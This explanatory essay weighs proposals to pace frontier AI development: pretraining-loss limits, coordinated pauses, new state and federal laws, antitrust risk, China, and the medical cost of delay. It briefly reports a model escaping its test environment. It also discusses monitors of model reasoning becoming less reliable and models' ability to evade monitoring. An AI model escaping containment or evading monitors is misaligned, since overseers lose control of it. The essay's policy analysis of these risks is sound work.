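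A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To measure a model, researchers run it on text that was not in its training data and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and remove the minus sign to get the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A lower number means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69 with the usual natural logarithms.

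overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right token a 37% chance, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

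Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below a certain score until they reached a milestone they had defined in advance for understanding and monitoring their models. The milestone could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which are becoming less reliable. Once developers reached it, they would set the next limit.

The companies could have little time to arrange a slowdown. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. These figures come from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on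 Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, though OpenAI concedes that its test text was small.

#### What a limit would miss

A limit on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and has produced much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released nearly three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

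Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection in the company's official reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published 12 days after the proposal. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached a limit first, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

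Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do once a limit existed. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, with almost no downside. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the danger of misalignment is greater. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, then make a bigger jump when the limit moved.

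The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) and its comments raise similar doubts. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 84. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their models score 0.70 and 0.56, and the second appears to be far past the limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the proposal wasn't meant to be that specific and that adjusting for tokens is easy. They are right about the adjustment, since a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

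Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Each company measures loss on its own private data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). An independent tester could run every model on the same text, but would have to keep it secret so that companies couldn't train their models to do badly on it, the reverse of how they normally cheat on tests. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

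Kaplan would rather use several measures together. Besides loss, he wants developers to track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This is sensible but harder to turn into a rule, because companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, would limit the computing power companies use for research, rather than the models they produce. He also doubts that anyone could soon find strong evidence that going past a limit was safe.

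In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures prefers a limit on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors. For example, a company might have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and the assessors would need a way to estimate the risk. AI Futures accepts that the system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

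The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic may matter more than the metric. OpenAI published a closely guarded figure despite some disadvantage to itself, and Anthropic answered with its own curve less than two weeks later. Askell and colleagues expect trust to grow through exchanges like this. Anthropic's response was also better than Zarkesh had feared.

### "We'll pause if you do"

In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, and discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training would have freed some chips, so OpenAI might have had less to lose than usual by pausing.

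Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on November 30. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), they argued that common standards would stop more cautious companies from losing out to the rest. They wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model passed a new threshold of ability. But they didn't explain who would enforce this, or give the government a role. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has also taken employees through three proposals the industry has discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

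Anthropic's safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework make some safeguards depend on what other developers do. But no leading developer appears to have promised to stop on a given date if named rivals also stop.

A company can easily promise to pause if its rivals do, because it gives up very little if they refuse. But two companies can both make this promise and then race forever without breaking it, so they need a way to start together. For instance, each company could sign a 60-day pause that takes effect only when all the others have signed. If evaluators checked every 14 days and any company could resume after a breach, a cheat would gain about two weeks before the others responded, which is a small enough loss for a careful company to risk.

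The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after a model escaped its test environment. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Both can be true, since a company can pause one run, add safeguards and start another, but a rival that had stopped in response might have felt cheated.

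The starting date of a shared pause would favour some companies over others. A developer that had just finished a strong model could sell it throughout the pause, while one that was about to begin training would have to keep selling its old model for longer. A waiting period after every new model would be fairer, because each company would wait at the same point in its own development cycle.

### What governments have done

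Governments could make much of this bargaining unnecessary by imposing the same rule on every company. In November Amodei proposed a US law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Little of what he proposed exists yet.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
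|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Adds annual independent audits from 2028 |
| **White House Accord** | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | Companies promise safety teams, outside auditors and common standards |
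| **FRONTIER Act** | Proposed in Congress | Creates a federal regulator but no binding safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Proposed in Congress | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on the growth of capabilities |

None of the state laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, but they make it easier to see what developers are doing, which could support an agreement about pace. Their penalties are small for companies of this size. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

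The White House Accord covers more of the companies that would need to slow down. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will apply them. Meta and SpaceX's membership matters because they are the American companies most likely to overtake a group of careful developers that slowed down without them. Altman has suggested using the Accord's promise of shared standards as a basis for talks on perplexity. But the commitments are voluntary, and setting up a safety team doesn't by itself slow AI development.

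Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three proposals in Congress. All would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly restrict the pace of progress. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei warned in September about models that might exist within 6 to 12 months.

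Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though more hopeful about domestic ones. He thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. The summer's incidents shifted Washington's position somewhat within a few months, but so far mostly towards commitments the companies were willing to make.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Two companies that agreed to delay their next models would be agreeing to give customers less, at least for a while. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so the risk is serious for companies with hundreds of millions of users.

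Some of those users, who subscribe to chatbots, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei published his plan. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the case rests on the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown. This looks like a weak basis, because companies may share an opinion, and may jointly ask the government for a law, without having agreed to restrict what they sell. Many new models also continued to come out that autumn, which doesn't help the plaintiffs' case.

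An actual agreement to slow down would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law, and a good motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry couldn't exempt itself.

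Askell and colleagues reply with an economic argument. A price war is bad for the companies in it and good for their customers, so the law is right to stop companies from agreeing to end one. But when companies race by cutting safety, much of the harm falls on the public, and cooperation can benefit everyone. A slowdown, however, would probably both reduce danger and let the leading companies charge more for their existing models.

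Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both may be right about different activities. Companies can share test methods, let in outside evaluators and delay their own models without agreeing to withhold anything customers want. A joint pause would need more legal protection. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace of development would solve the problem more completely, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

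### Would the leaders write rules that suit themselves?

Karpf's broader charge that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic has some merit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for a federal law requiring regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic already published risk reports, so its rivals would have had more to change. Karpf would rather see the government use its existing powers, and cites the former regulator Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

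That would help when harm has already happened and someone can trace it to a company. It would do less about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. A rule can favour the company that proposed it and still be a good rule. If Anthropic admits evaluators first, a law that makes every company admit them will suit Anthropic, but the public also gets evaluators at OpenAI and xAI. A better test is whether the company would accept a version that hurt it. Anthropic would have to obey the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law, and as one of the two leaders it would have a lot to lose.

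Experience in other industries supports Karpf on enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in American nuclear power with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. The nuclear programme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and punish companies that ignore it. No regulator yet supports the AI companies' evaluators and auditors in this way. The companies can usefully work out the details of inspection now, but somebody else should have the power to make them continue.

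### China and other outsiders

An agreement among the leaders can last only as long as they stay ahead of developers who haven't joined. Suppose an outsider is seven months behind, about the average lag for Chinese developers. If the leaders stop completely, the outsider catches up in seven months. If they halve their speed, catching up takes 14 months, in which the leaders make what would have been seven months of progress at full speed. Either way, they gain seven extra months to work on safety. The real gain could be higher if outsiders depend on copying the leaders' models, or lower if a pause lets outsiders hire the leaders' staff or steal their methods.

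*AI pause will likely backfire*, from an earlier round of this debate, predicts that a pause would either have the support of too few countries or never begin. That is a good objection to an indefinite halt, but it is less persuasive against a slowdown of a few months, which the leading companies could end if a company outside the agreement got too close to catching up. They would need to agree in advance what "too close" meant, or each would be tempted to claim that a rival in China had caught up as an excuse to end the slowdown.

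Amodei notes one modest step by the United States and China. During a state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit AI development, but it carries little risk for either side and could show each whether the other reports honestly. Verifying that both had slowed down would be much harder. Each government can probably find the other's largest data centres, but it can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, and neither is likely to welcome the other's inspectors.

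Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, about his June essay, criticises him for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that excludes autocracies. Export controls protect the American lead, so the United States would lose less if China broke an agreement. But China would gain less from a slowdown that kept it permanently behind, and would have more reason to suspect that the slowdown was meant to do so.

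The two policies can coexist. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed agreements limiting nuclear weapons. But those agreements came when the two sides were roughly equal and each could count much of the other's arsenal by satellite. China might want something in return for slowing down while it is behind, such as access to some chips or to the benefits of American models. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls, which leaves American negotiators little to offer.

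### Does slowing down cost lives?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. If he is right, delaying AI means some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, delaying it by a year would lead to 20 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, that delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. For a delay of 126 days, Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day waiting period, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

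People who put the chance of extinction at 10% will think this is clearly worthwhile. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the year's delay, because even removing the risk entirely wouldn't make up for the deaths caused by the delay. The calculation also assumes that medical advances would be held back for the full length of the delay, which is probably too pessimistic. Researchers could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and new drugs would still need trials in people, which take years.

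How much a delay reduces risk also depends on how developers use the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they spent it on alignment. But Anthropic warns that under a limit on pretraining, they could spend it looking for better ways to train the next model. The delay would then harm patients and make hardly anyone safer.
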